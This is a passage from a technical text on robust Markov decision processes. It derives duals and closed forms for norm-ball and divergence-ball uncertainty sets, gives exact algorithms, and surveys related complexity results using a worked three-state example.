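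In the three-state example, p̂ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), v = (10, 6, 2) and the 1-norm ball has radius 0.2. If y = (−4, 0, 4), every entry of v + y is 6, p̂ᵀy is −1.2, and the norm term is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The bound is therefore 6 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 6.4. The model (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has the same expected value, so both this model and y are optimal.

### From y to the span seminorm

The vector y has one entry per state, and its role is clearer after a change of variables. Let ω be the smallest entry of v + y, and let u = v + y − ω1, where 1 is the vector of ones. Then u ≥ 0 and y = u + ω1 − v. Since the entries of p̂ sum to one, the objective becomes

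ω − p̂ᵀ(u + ω1 − v) − β‖u + ω1 − v‖_* = p̂ᵀ(v − u) − β‖v − u − ω1‖_*

Conversely, take any u ≥ 0 and any ω, and let y = u + ω1 − v. The smallest entry of v + y is at least ω, so the original objective at this y is at least as large as the right-hand side. The two maximisations therefore have the same value.

The number ω now appears only inside the norm, and the best ω makes that norm as small as possible. For the p-norm, whose dual is the q-norm, the smallest value is the span seminorm

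κ_q(v) = min over ω of ‖v − ω1‖_q

κ_q measures how much v varies between states. It is zero exactly when all entries of v are equal, and adding a constant to every entry does not change it. For q = ∞, the best ω is halfway between the largest and smallest entries, so κ_∞ is half their difference, which is 4 in the example. The next section covers the computation for other q.

With this notation, the inner minimum over a p-norm ball is

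min pᵀv = max over u ≥ 0 of [ p̂ᵀ(v − u) − β κ_q(v − u) ]

Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2023), in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, state this formula for every p ≥ 1 and use it to count how many samples a robust planner needs. They write the span seminorm as sp_q and use κ with a set as subscript for the worst-case value, whereas Kumar and colleagues use κ for the seminorm, as here. Kumar and colleagues also call the seminorm the variance function, although for q = 2 it is the square root of a sum of squared deviations.

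### One dual, three formulas

Two simpler formulas in the literature for the same ball come from fixing some of this dual's variables. They correspond to different choices of the set on which f is finite.

Suppose f is linear on the whole space, so that no constraint but the ball remains. Its conjugate is then finite at a single point, which leaves y = −v as the only choice. In the new variables, u = 0 and ω = 0, and the dual is

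p̂ᵀv − β‖v‖_*

Derman and colleagues use the theorem this way. They write the reward and transition uncertainty as indicator functions, take f to be linear in each case, and find that the penalty for a ball is its radius times a dual norm. For a single action, the penalty for uncertain transitions is γβ‖v‖_* after discounting. Since their f is finite everywhere, the core condition holds for any non-empty set. The theorem adds little here, because with only one admissible y it gives min pᵀv = −σ_U(−v), which follows from the definition of the support function.

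Now suppose f is linear on all vectors whose entries sum to one, including vectors with negative entries. The conjugate is finite when y is −v plus a constant, so ω is free and u = 0. The dual becomes

p̂ᵀv − β κ_q(v)

Kumar and colleagues derived this formula by requiring the deviations from p̂ to sum to zero. Both ω and u become free variables only when f is restricted to the simplex, and the formula is then exact.

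The table compares the three on the example, for 1-norm balls of radius 0.2 and 1.2.

| Formula | Conditions on p | Free dual variables | Radius 0.2 | Radius 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p̂ᵀv − β‖v‖_* | within the radius | none | 5.2 | −4.8 |
| p̂ᵀv − β κ_q(v) | within the radius, sums to one | ω | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| max over u ≥ 0 of p̂ᵀ(v − u) − β κ_q(v − u) | within the radius, sums to one, non-negative | ω and u | 6.4 | 2.8 |

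As the previous section showed, the adversary in the ball-alone formula can remove probability from one state without adding it to another. At radius 1.2 it chooses (−0.7, 0.3, 0.2), which gives −4.8, far below the worst state's value of 2. The zero-sum formula is exact at the smaller radius. At radius 1.2 it chooses (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8), which is not a probability vector because its first entry is negative, although the resulting value of 2.4 looks plausible because it lies between 2 and 10. The true worst-case model is (0, 0.2, 0.8), whose expected value is 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8.

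The exact value at radius 1.2 comes from u = (4, 0, 0). It lowers the best state's value from 10 to 6, so v − u = (6, 6, 2). The nominal expectation falls to 5.2, but the span seminorm falls from 4 to 2, and 5.2 − 1.2 × 2 = 2.8. Here u₁ = 4 is the multiplier on the constraint p₁ ≥ 0. The adversary has already moved all probability out of the first state and must take any more from the second, which lowers the expected value by 4 per unit instead of 8. If it could push p₁ slightly below zero, it would lower the expected value by a further 8 − 4 = 4 per unit. The states with positive probability in the worst-case model have uᵢ = 0 because their constraints do not bind.

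The zero-sum formula is exact up to radius 1.0, which corresponds to a total variation radius of 0.5, where the penalty in the previous section stopped growing in proportion to the radius. It remains exact above radius 0.4 even though half the radius then exceeds the smallest nominal probability, 0.2, and some vectors in the zero-sum ball therefore have negative entries.

### Why the simpler formulas are safe

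Fixing variables in a maximisation cannot increase its value. For every v, p̂ and β, the ball-alone formula is therefore at most the zero-sum formula, which is at most the true minimum, so neither simpler formula overestimates the worst-case expected value.

By weak duality, a program that searches for u and stops early still returns a valid lower bound. At radius 1.2, the choice u = (2, 0, 0) gives a nominal term of 5 × 0.8 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 6.2 and a bound of 6.2 − 1.2 × 3 = 2.6, which is below the true minimum. A program that searches for the model p and stops early overestimates the minimum instead. It might return (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which is within the radius and has an expected value of 4, so the true minimum lies between 2.6 and 4.

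If a simpler formula is safe for a single update, it is also safe for the value function. Let T be the exact robust update for some policy and T′ the update that uses one of the simpler formulas, so that T′v ≤ Tv for every v. Suppose T′ has a fixed point w, which requires a limit on the radius that a later section covers. Then w = T′w ≤ Tw. Because the adversary's probabilities are non-negative, T is monotone, meaning that raising its input never lowers its output. Applying T repeatedly therefore gives w ≤ Tw ≤ T²w ≤ …, and this sequence converges to the true worst-case value of the policy. The policy will therefore do at least as well as w against every model in the set. The argument doesn't require T′ to be monotone.

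Derman and colleagues prove the underlying fact in a slightly different form, namely that the robust value of a policy is the largest v that satisfies v ≤ Tv under every model in the set. Their 2021 proof treated the robust update as linear, although it contains a minimum. Kumar noticed the mistake, and Derman and colleagues corrected the proof in the 2023 article by working with one nearly worst model, whose update has no minimum, which left the result unchanged.

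### What the dropped constraints were doing

As discussed for coherent risk measures, each simplex constraint implies a property of the worst-case value. Probabilities sum to one, so adding a constant to every state's value adds the same constant to the worst case. They are also non-negative, so raising a state's value never lowers the worst case.

The ball-alone formula lacks the first property, as the previous section showed for the 1-norm. With a 2-norm ball of radius 0.2, its penalty is 0.2 × √140, or about 2.4, while the true loss is 0.2 × κ₂(v) = 0.2 × √32, or about 1.13. Adding 100 to every value leaves the true loss unchanged but raises the penalty to about 36.7. The formula then gives a worst case of about 70.5, although every state is worth at least 102.

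This can change decisions. Suppose the radius is only 0.01 and the alternative is an action with a nominal expectation of 7.0 and no uncertainty. Under the ball-alone formula, the uncertain action is worth 7.2 − 0.12 = 7.08, so it is preferred. After 100 is added to every value, the uncertain action is worth 107.2 − 1.84 = 105.36 and the certain one is worth 107, so the certain action is preferred. With γ = 0.9, paying the decision maker 10 extra at every step, whatever happens, raises all ordinary values by 100, and such a payment should not affect any choice. The zero-sum formula removes the problem because optimising over ω subtracts the best constant before the norm is taken.

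The zero-sum formula still loses monotonicity when the radius is large. In the example with 1-norm radius 1.2, increasing the value of the best state from 10 to 11 raises the nominal expectation by 0.5 to 7.7 and κ_∞ from 4 to 4.5, so the formula falls from 2.4 to 2.3. The exact value stays at 2.8 because the adversary has already removed all probability from that state.

### The dispute over the simplex constraints

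Kumar and colleagues objected in 2022 that the ball-alone set is unrealistic because many of its transition models have rows that do not sum to one. Ho and colleagues repeat the objection in 2026 and add that the set does not enforce non-negativity either. They conclude that the resulting policies can be conservative and note that the method needs a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of states.

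Derman and colleagues reply in their 2023 article that constraining the models to the simplex yields less conservative policies but requires additional computation. On a grid of 25 cells, evaluating one policy took 54.8 seconds when the program solved an optimisation problem in every update, 0.02 seconds with the ball-alone penalty and 0.008 seconds with no robustness. Both robust computations returned the same value, which confirms the penalty formula for its own uncertainty set but does not test whether that set is sensible.

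The two simple formulas take nearly the same time to compute. Both ‖v‖_* and κ_q(v) depend only on v, so a program computes either of them once per sweep and uses the result for every state and action. For the 1-norm, the first requires finding the largest absolute value, and the second requires finding the largest and smallest values. There is little reason to accept the distortions of the ball-alone formula to save so little time. Computing time is a stronger objection to the exact formula, because the best u depends on p̂ and the program has to find it separately for every state-action pair.

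The 2023 article also describes Kumar and colleagues as constraining all models to the simplex. Their formula requires only that the entries sum to one, as Clavier and colleagues point out. Non-negativity depends on the assumption that the radius is small enough, and no positive radius is small enough if any entry of p̂ is zero. Kumar and colleagues partly fix this by forbidding the adversary to use next states that no action can reach from the current state. The problem remains when an entry is zero for one action and positive for another.

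This can change which action looks best. Suppose two actions have equal rewards, v = (10, 6, 2), and the 1-norm radius is 0.2 for both. Action A has the nominal model (0.5, 0, 0.5) and a nominal expectation of 6.0, while action B has (0, 0.95, 0.05) and 5.8. The zero-sum formula subtracts 0.8 from each, which gives 5.2 and 5.0, so A still looks better. The true worst cases are 5.2 for A and 5.4 for B. Since B never reaches the best state, the adversary can only move probability from the state worth 6 to the state worth 2, which lowers the expectation by 0.4. The formula's value of 5.0 comes from the vector (−0.1, 0.95, 0.15), which is not a probability distribution because it has a negative entry.

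More generally, if every state-action pair has the same radius and the problem has no terminal states, each simple formula subtracts the same amount everywhere. This is equivalent to subtracting a constant from all rewards, so the robust policy is the ordinary one. With equal radii, only the non-negativity constraints can make the two policies differ. The simple formulas change the policy when the radii differ between actions, for instance because some actions have less data.

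Clavier and colleagues accept the extra search for a different reason. Their analysis depends on the robust update being a γ-contraction for every radius, which holds when all models lie in the simplex. They call the two earlier sets relaxations of the true problem that allow practical algorithms but leave the formulation inexact. By the ordering above, the relaxed values are never higher than the exact ones, but the example with A and B shows that relaxation can still change the ranking of actions.

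### Comparison with Lagrange and linear-programming duality

The more familiar route to the same dual uses Lagrange multipliers, which charge a price for violating each constraint. The inner problem has three kinds of constraint: the entries of p sum to one, no entry is negative, and the distance to p̂ is at most β. Let their multipliers be ω, u ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0. Write p = p̂ + d. The Lagrangian, which is the objective plus the charges, is then

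p̂ᵀ(v − u) − λβ + (v − u − ω1)ᵀd + λ‖d‖

We now minimise over d, which is unconstrained. If ‖v − u − ω1‖_* ≤ λ, the sum of the last two terms is never negative, so d = 0 is optimal. If the dual norm is larger than λ, the sum is negative in some direction, and moving further in that direction sends it to −∞. The dual problem is therefore to maximise p̂ᵀ(v − u) − λβ subject to λ ≥ ‖v − u − ω1‖_*. The best λ equals the norm, and the formula with the span seminorm follows.

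The variables ω and u of the previous derivation are thus the multipliers of the two simplex constraints. Setting u = 0 therefore drops the non-negativity constraint, and setting ω = 0 as well drops the sum constraint. Lagrange duality usually relies on Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point that satisfies the ball constraint strictly. The nominal model is such a point whenever β > 0, so both routes need the same assumption. The Fenchel-Rockafellar route is shorter because the support function of the ball replaces the multiplier λ and the minimisation over d.

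For the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, the inner problem is also a linear program. With the 1-norm, we introduce a variable tᵢ for each state i, require −tᵢ ≤ pᵢ − p̂ᵢ ≤ tᵢ, and require the tᵢ to sum to at most β. The dual linear program maximises p̂ᵀ(v − u) − λβ subject to −λ ≤ vᵢ − uᵢ − ω ≤ λ for each state i. This is the same Lagrange dual, with the ∞-norm written out entry by entry. Linear-programming duality requires only a feasible point and a finite minimum, so it also holds when β = 0. It does not apply to the 2-norm, whose ball has a curved boundary.

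Derman and colleagues describe Fenchel-Rockafellar duality as a generalisation of linear-programming duality and suggest that this may be why their method handles any norm, whereas the earlier algorithms of Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann were limited to the 1-norm. The theorem's formula does include the linear-programming formula as a special case. If f(x) = cᵀx for x ≥ 0 and g is the indicator of a single point b, the left side minimises cᵀx subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. The right side, after replacing y by −y, maximises bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≤ c, which is the standard dual. But the core condition requires that Ax = b still has a non-negative solution after any small change to b, and linear-programming duality needs no such assumption. A separate version of the theorem for polyhedral functions removes it.

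The suggested explanation is less convincing, because Lagrange duality also handles any norm, as the derivation above shows. The penalty of Derman and colleagues has such a simple form for every norm mainly because their set leaves out the simplex constraints. The algorithms for the 1-norm kept those constraints, and much of the work in these algorithms went into handling them.

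## Norm balls: closed forms and exact algorithms

For a p-norm ball of radius β, the inner minimum is p̂ᵀv − βκ_q(v) as long as no probability falls below zero. This turns the robust update into the rule of Kumar and colleagues:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ p̂ᵀv − γβ(s,a) κ_q(v) ]

The only new step is computing κ_q(v) once per sweep. For larger radii, finding the exact minimum takes a little more computation. For some norms, nobody knows whether exact computation is feasible.

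### Evaluating the span seminorm

Since κ_q(v) is the smallest q-norm of v − ω1, computing it means finding the best constant ω. For three norms, ω is a familiar statistic and κ_q has a closed form:

- For the 1-norm ball, q = ∞ and the best ω is halfway between the largest and smallest values. κ_∞(v) is half the range.
- For the 2-norm ball, q = 2 and the best ω is the mean. κ₂(v) is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean.
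- For the ∞-norm ball, q = 1 and the best ω is the median. κ₁(v) is the sum of the top half of the values minus the sum of the bottom half. With an odd number of states, the middle value drops out.

In the three-state example, v = (10, 6, 2) is symmetric, so ω = 6 in all three cases. If the middle value were 9, ω would be 6, 7 and 9, respectively.

For any other finite q > 1, setting the derivative of Σ|vᵢ − ω|^q to zero gives

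Σ sign(vᵢ − ω) |vᵢ − ω|^(q−1) = 0

The left side falls as ω rises, so a bisection search between the smallest and largest values finds the solution. The same equation yields the worst-case model. Hölder's inequality is tight for the deviation with entries

dᵢ = −β · sign(vᵢ − ω) |vᵢ − ω|^(q−1) / κ_q(v)^(q−1)

and these entries sum to zero because ω solves the equation. With the 2-norm, the adversary changes each state's probability in proportion to the distance of its value from the mean. With the 1-norm, it moves β/2 from the best state to the worst and leaves the rest alone. With the ∞-norm, it takes β from every state above the median and gives β to every state below it.

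The table applies this to the example, with p̂ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and radius 0.2. The last column gives the radius up to which the closed form is exact for this v.

| Ball | κ_q(v) | Worst-case model | Worst-case value | Exact up to radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | κ_∞ = 4 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 2-norm | κ₂ = √32 ≈ 5.66 | (0.359, 0.3, 0.341) | 6.07 | 0.71 |
| ∞-norm | κ₁ = 8 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 5.6 | 0.5 |

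The values decrease down the table because the balls get larger. The ∞-norm of a vector is at most its 2-norm, which is at most its 1-norm, so at equal radius the 1-norm ball lies inside the 2-norm ball, which lies inside the ∞-norm ball. The difference is small with three states but very large with many. If 500 states are worth 10 and another 500 are worth 2, κ_∞ is still 4, but κ₂ is about 126 and κ₁ is 4,000. A radius of 0.2 then gives a sensible penalty of 0.8 for the 1-norm ball but a meaningless one of 800 for the ∞-norm ball, so an analyst who switches norms has to choose the radius again.

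### When the closed forms are exact

Kumar and colleagues choose radii small enough that the whole ball consists of valid distributions. A weaker condition is enough for a single update, since the closed form is exact for a given v if the worst-case vector it implies has no negative entry. In the example, the first state's probability reaches zero at the radii in the last column of the table. All three worst-case models then equal (0, 0.3, 0.7), with value 3.2.

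Since v changes from sweep to sweep, it helps to know when the closed forms are exact for every v. This holds if and only if the smallest nominal probability is at least the most that the ball can reduce the probability of a single state. That amount is β/2 for the 1-norm, β√((S−1)/S) for the 2-norm with S states, and β for the ∞-norm. The smallest nominal probability in the example is 0.2, so at radius 0.2 all three closed forms are exact for every v, though the ∞-norm meets the condition with equality.

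As the previous section noted, no positive radius passes this test if p̂ has a zero entry, and in most large problems nearly all entries are zero. For example, a robot on a grid can reach only the neighbouring cells in one step. If the analyst forbids impossible transitions, as Kumar and colleagues do, the program computes κ_q over the allowed next states only. Suppose the example had a fourth state, worth −30 and unreachable from s. Including that state would give κ_∞ = 20 and a worst case of 3.2, while excluding it leaves the worst case at 6.4.

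This is somewhat slower, because the program has to compute κ_q for each state. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* also gives each state-action pair its own list of possible next states. This corrects the comparison of actions A and B in the previous section. Action B reaches only the states worth 6 and 2, over which κ_∞ is 2, so the closed form gives 5.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 5.4, the true worst case. The correction is valid only if the missing transition is impossible. If p̂ was estimated from a few trials, a zero may only mean that the event has not happened yet, and forbidding it excludes the kind of error that robustness should cover.

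### Clipping the values

For total variation balls there is an exact formula that holds at every radius. Let ρ = β/2 be the total variation radius. The exact dual from the previous section is

min pᵀv = max over u ≥ 0 of [ p̂ᵀ(v − u) − 2ρ κ_∞(v − u) ]

Here u has one entry per state, but a single number determines the best u. Let w = v − u, and let α be the largest entry of w. Every entry of w is at most vᵢ and at most α, so it is at most min(vᵢ, α). If we replace w by the vector with entries min(vᵢ, α), the nominal expectation cannot fall. When α is at least min v, the range cannot grow either, because the smallest entry of w is no higher than min v. A threshold below min v is never useful, since it would give a bound of at most α. So the best u only cuts off the values above some threshold α, and the dual becomes

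min pᵀv = max over α of [ p̂ᵀ min(v, α) − ρ(α − min v) ]

where α runs from min v to max v and min(v, α) clips each entry of v at α.

At ρ = 0.6 (radius 1.2 in the 1-norm), the best threshold is α = 6. This threshold lowers the best state's value from 10 to 6, as u = (4, 0, 0) did in the previous section, and gives the same worst case of 2.8. With α = 10, all values stay unchanged and the formula reduces to the closed form.

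As α increases, the first term rises at a rate equal to the nominal probability of the states worth more than α, and the second falls at rate ρ. The best threshold is therefore the value at which the nominal probability, summed from the best state downwards, reaches ρ. If the states with the highest value have total nominal probability at least ρ, no values are clipped. The 1-norm closed form thus holds if and only if half the radius is at most that total probability.

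We can also read the formula as an average. The adversary discards the best fraction ρ of outcomes and replaces it with the worst state, so

min pᵀv = (1 − ρ) × (average over the worst 1 − ρ of outcomes) + ρ · min v

The average in brackets is the conditional value at risk from the section on support functions. The contamination formula has the same form but uses the expectation p̂ᵀv instead of the average over the worst outcomes.

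### The sorting algorithm

A program can find the worst-case model for a total variation ball directly:

1. Sort the states by value.
2. Add ρ to the probability of the worst state. If that would take it above one, add only what brings it to one.
3. Remove the same total amount from the other states, starting with the best and emptying each one before going on to the next.

At ρ = 0.6 this produces (0, 0.2, 0.8), the worst-case model from the previous section.

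The resulting distribution is optimal because its expected value equals a dual lower bound. Let α be the value of the last state from which the program removes probability. The removed probability contributed p̂ᵀ max(v − α, 0) + ρα to the nominal expectation, and it now contributes ρ · min v. The new expectation is therefore p̂ᵀ min(v, α) − ρ(α − min v), which is the dual bound at α.

The program sorts v only once per sweep, in about S log S steps. Each state-action pair then needs one pass through its next states in sorted order, which takes at most S steps. The ordinary update also reads up to S probabilities per pair, so a robust sweep takes the same order of time as an ordinary one.

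For the 2-norm, the worst-case model at any radius has entries max(0, p̂ᵢ − t(vᵢ − ω)). For each t > 0, bisection finds the ω that makes the entries sum to one, and an outer search increases t until the distance from p̂ reaches the radius. At radius 0.9, the example's worst-case model is (0, 0.084, 0.916), with value 2.33, whereas the closed form gives 2.11. For other p between 1 and ∞, the same method works with (vᵢ − ω) replaced by sign(vᵢ − ω)|vᵢ − ω|^(q−1).

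### Weighted norms and intervals

An analyst who trusts some transition probabilities more than others can give those probabilities larger weights in a weighted 1-norm ball, which contains the distributions p with Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| ≤ β. Changing pᵢ uses more of the budget β when wᵢ is large. Moving one unit of probability from state i to state j uses wᵢ + wⱼ of the budget and lowers the expectation by vᵢ − vⱼ, so the adversary looks for the pair with the largest ratio (vᵢ − vⱼ)/(wᵢ + wⱼ).

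Weights can change which state receives the moved probability. With weights (1, 1, 4) in the example, each unit of probability moved from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 8 and uses 5 units of budget. Moving it to the middle state instead lowers the value by 4 and uses 2 units, a larger loss per unit of budget. A budget of 0.2 therefore allows moving 0.1 to the middle state, and the worst-case model is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with value 6.8. The matching seminorm is the minimum over ω of max |vᵢ − ω|/wᵢ. Here it equals 2, at ω = 8, which gives the same worst-case value, 7.2 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. Sorting by value alone no longer solves the problem, but Zhong and Ye report that Ho and coauthors found fast exact updates for these sets in 2018.

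Interval sets give each probability its own limits, lᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ hᵢ. They arise from computing a separate confidence interval for each transition. The exact algorithm starts every state at its lower limit, then gives the remaining probability to the worst state up to its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. The ∞-norm ball is the special case lᵢ = max(0, p̂ᵢ − β) and hᵢ = min(1, p̂ᵢ + β). At radius 0.2 the example has lower limits (0.3, 0.1, 0) and upper limits (0.7, 0.5, 0.4), which leaves 0.6 of probability to distribute. The worst state receives 0.4 and the middle one 0.2, which gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) as in the table. Because the limits keep every probability between 0 and 1, the method is exact at every radius. At radius 0.6 it returns 2.8, where the closed form gives 2.4.

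Zhong and Ye turn a weighted ∞-norm ball into intervals by replacing β with β/wᵢ. A weight of zero gives the interval [0, 1].

### Irrational values and sums of roots

In the example, the 2-norm worst case at radius 0.2 is exactly 7.2 − 0.8√2, which is irrational even though every input is rational. Under the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, the worst-case models come from adding and subtracting the inputs, so their entries are rational. A policy's value against such a model is also rational because it solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients.

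Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues showed in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* that this difference has a large effect on which balls allow a strongly polynomial algorithm. The number of arithmetic operations in such an algorithm depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the data have, and the intermediate numbers stay reasonably short.

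The algorithm is policy iteration with two nested loops. The inner loop fixes the decision maker's policy and improves the adversary's model. It solves the linear system for the current model, recomputes the worst-case distribution in every state, and repeats until the model stops changing. The outer loop then improves the decision maker's actions. For n states and m actions, the outer loop takes on the order of nm · log(1 − γ)/log γ rounds for any compact uncertainty set. The factor log(1 − γ)/log γ is about 22 at γ = 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and 6,900 at 0.999, which is why the result assumes a fixed discount factor.

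The inner loop is harder to bound. Treating every corner of the uncertainty set as an action of the adversary makes the inner problem an ordinary MDP, but the known bounds for MDPs grow with the number of actions, and a 1-norm ball can have exponentially many corners. Asadi and colleagues instead track cumulative transition probabilities relative to the adversary's optimal distribution, which lets them rule out whole regions of the set at a time. At fixed γ, this gives a bound on the order of n³ log² n rounds for the inner loop under both the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. The bound is new for the 1-norm and improves an earlier one by a factor of n for the ∞-norm.

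For integer p above 1, Asadi and colleagues instead prove that deciding whether a state's robust value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as the p-ROOT-SUM problem, even when the policy is fixed and only the adversary chooses. That problem is to decide, given positive integers a₁, …, aₙ and an integer K, whether the sum of the p-th roots of the aᵢ is at least K. For p = 2, suppose a state leads with equal probability to many others, each with a 2-norm ball around its own transition probabilities. The first state's value then contains the average of many square roots, so comparing it with a threshold means comparing a sum of square roots with a number. For other p, the seminorm contains q-th roots instead of p-th roots, so the proof first has to show that the two kinds of root-sum problem are equivalent. One direction is immediate because the q-th root of an integer is the p-th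 root of a power of that integer. For p = 3, for example, the terms have the form a^(2/3), which is the cube root of a².

A sum of square roots can be hard to compare with an integer because the two can be very close. For example, √3 + √20 + √23 exceeds 11 by less than 0.00002, so a calculation to four decimals cannot determine which is larger. With more and larger integers under the roots, the gap can be far smaller, and nobody has proved that a reasonable number of digits always suffices. Exact ties are easier to detect. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (Elder, 2026) shows that a sum of square roots of positive integers equals an integer only if every integer under a root is a perfect square, which a program can check quickly.

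The square-root version has been open since 1976 and is not known to be in NP. Asadi and colleagues show that the robust problem belongs to the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) places that entire class in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes built on counting solutions. The counting hierarchy is contained in PSPACE, the previous upper bound.

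A planner who can tolerate a small error can use value iteration for every norm, with the closed forms or with the searches for larger radii. Starting within 10 of the answer at γ = 0.9, it needs 153 sweeps to bring the error below one millionth. Rounding the square roots in each update adds at most ten times the rounding error of a single update, because the errors accumulate as 1 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to 10. The hardness concerns only instances whose value lies extremely close to the threshold, where a planner would rarely care which side it is on. Asadi and colleagues still see reasons to want exact values. An approximation within a fixed percentage can be much harder than one within a fixed amount, and for some stochastic games it is enough to recover the exact value.

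### One linear program for polyhedral sets

The 1-norm, weighted 1-norm and interval sets are all polyhedra, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities define each one. Even so, the linear program for an ordinary MDP does not extend directly to the robust problem. That program minimises Σ v(s) subject to v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γp̂ᵀv for every state and action, and replacing p̂ᵀv with min pᵀv makes the constraints nonconvex.

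Suppose an adversary can send the decision maker to either of two states worth x and y, with reward r = 0 and discount factor γ = 0.9. The constraint is v(s) ≥ 0.9 · min(x, y). Setting v(s) = 0 satisfies it when (x, y) is (0, 10) or (10, 0), but not at their average, (5, 5), where the right-hand side is 4.5.

A fixed policy causes no such trouble. Its value is the largest v with v(s) ≤ r + γ min pᵀv, and the dual from the previous section makes this constraint linear. For a 1-norm ball, a program adds variables u ≥ 0, ω and λ for each state and requires

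v(s) ≤ r + γ[ p̂ᵀ(v − u) − λβ ] and −λ ≤ vᵢ − uᵢ − ω ≤ λ for every i

Zhong and Ye credit Suilen and Pérez (2026) with a polynomial-size linear program for evaluating a fixed policy under general polyhedral transition sets.

Choosing the policy as well requires a maximum and a minimum in the same program. Zhong and Ye combine them by writing a finite sequence of policy-iteration steps into the constraints, where each step evaluates the policy and then improves its actions. The optimal solutions of this program give the robust optimal value and every optimal stationary policy, including randomised ones. Grand-Clément and Petrik had earlier obtained convex formulations only for an approximation with an entropy penalty.

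For a fixed discount factor, the program has on the order of A·N variables and constraints, where A is the number of state-action pairs and N measures the size of the input, including the descriptions of all uncertainty sets. For 500 states, 10 actions and 1-norm balls, N is about 15 million and A·N is about 75 billion. The program matters for theory but is impractical for problems of this kind.

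For computation, Zhong and Ye analyse policy iteration itself. With S states and a fixed discount factor, it takes on the order of

(A − S + 1) · [ (1 + G)(S³ + C_in) + C_out ]

arithmetic operations. G controls how many rounds the evaluation of a policy takes. C_in is the cost of the inner minimisations for one action per state, C_out is their cost for all state-action pairs, and S³ is the cost of solving a linear system. With sorting, C_in for the 1-norm is of order S², so during evaluation the linear systems cost more than the adversary does. The analysis sharpens the bounds of Asadi and colleagues and adds explicit strongly polynomial bounds for interval and weighted 1-norm sets and for transport-cost balls, which a later section covers.

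Zhong and Ye also proved a converse, that every linear program reduces to a robust MDP of their kind, even at fixed discount. This looked like a barrier when their paper appeared in October 2026, because a strongly polynomial algorithm for the whole class would have settled whether linear programming has one. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method had solved linear programs in polynomial time decades earlier, but its number of operations grows with the number of digits in the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

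On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Combined with Zhong and Ye's construction, which builds the linear program to be solved, it implies that every (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with rational polyhedral uncertainty sets has a strongly polynomial algorithm at fixed discount. This is an inference from the two results, since in October Zhong and Ye had said only that advances in linear programming could yield new algorithms and bounds for robust MDPs. The gain is that the result covers sets that had no explicit bound, such as those whose constraints tie the reward to the transition probabilities. For the balls in this section, policy iteration with sorting remains the better method.

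The new algorithm does not help with the 2-norm. A linear program with rational data that has an optimal solution has a rational optimal value, so that value cannot be 7.2 − 0.8√2. Elder similarly notes that, in square-root comparison, writing x ≥ √a as a linear constraint would put the unknown root into the data. One extension in OpenAI's preprint allows a single constraint that bounds a 2-norm, which handles a comparison with one root. With k roots, the standard encoding needs k such constraints, and Elder shows that it then does not satisfy the extension's hypotheses. Polyhedral sets can also produce irrational values if they are only s-rectangular, and Zhong and Ye use this to rule out a rational linear program from which one could read off the solution.

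The results so far hold the discount factor γ fixed. If γ is part of the input, it may be so close to 1 that a bound containing 1/(1 − γ) becomes exponential in the number of digits. Zhong and Ye show that an exact linear program of polynomial size would then yield a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, two-player games on graphs whose complexity has long been open. Such an algorithm may now exist. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists among the November results a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, to which parity games reduce. However, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes an OpenAI preprint on such games with a weaker bound, 2 to the power of a constant times the squared logarithm of the input length. That bound would not give a polynomial-time algorithm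 for parity games, for which Calude and coauthors already had a bound of the same general kind in 2017. Using a construction from the linear programming preprint, Lu and colleagues reach a polynomial bound that does not depend on the discount factor, but only for games with a fixed number of random positions, whereas a robust MDP usually has one for every state-action pair.

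## Kullback-Leibler and other divergence balls

In a norm ball, a fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.4 counts the same as a fall from 0.1 to zero. Statisticians usually compare distributions through the ratios pᵢ/p̂ᵢ instead. Balls defined by these ratios have duals with one or two variables, and the formulas stay exact at large radii without a separate correction for negative probabilities.

### From one variable per state to two

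Let φ be a convex function with φ(1) = 0 and φ(t) = +∞ for t < 0. The φ-divergence of p from p̂ is

D(p, p̂) = Σ p̂ᵢ φ(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ)

The divergence D(p, p̂) is zero at p = p̂ and never negative, because the average of φ(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) under p̂ is at least φ of the average ratio, which is φ(1) = 0. The uncertainty set contains all distributions p with D(p, p̂) ≤ ρ. We assume for now that every p̂ᵢ is positive.

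Write tᵢ = pᵢ/p̂ᵢ, and let λ ≥ 0 and η be the multipliers on the divergence limit and on the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The Lagrangian is

Σ p̂ᵢtᵢvᵢ + λ(Σ p̂ᵢφ(tᵢ) − ρ) + η(1 − Σ p̂ᵢtᵢ) = η − λρ − Σ p̂ᵢ[ tᵢ(η − vᵢ) − λφ(tᵢ) ]

Each bracket on the right contains the ratio of a single state, so the adversary can choose the ratios one at a time. The largest value of a bracket is λφ*((η − vᵢ)/λ), where φ* is the convex conjugate of φ. This gives the dual

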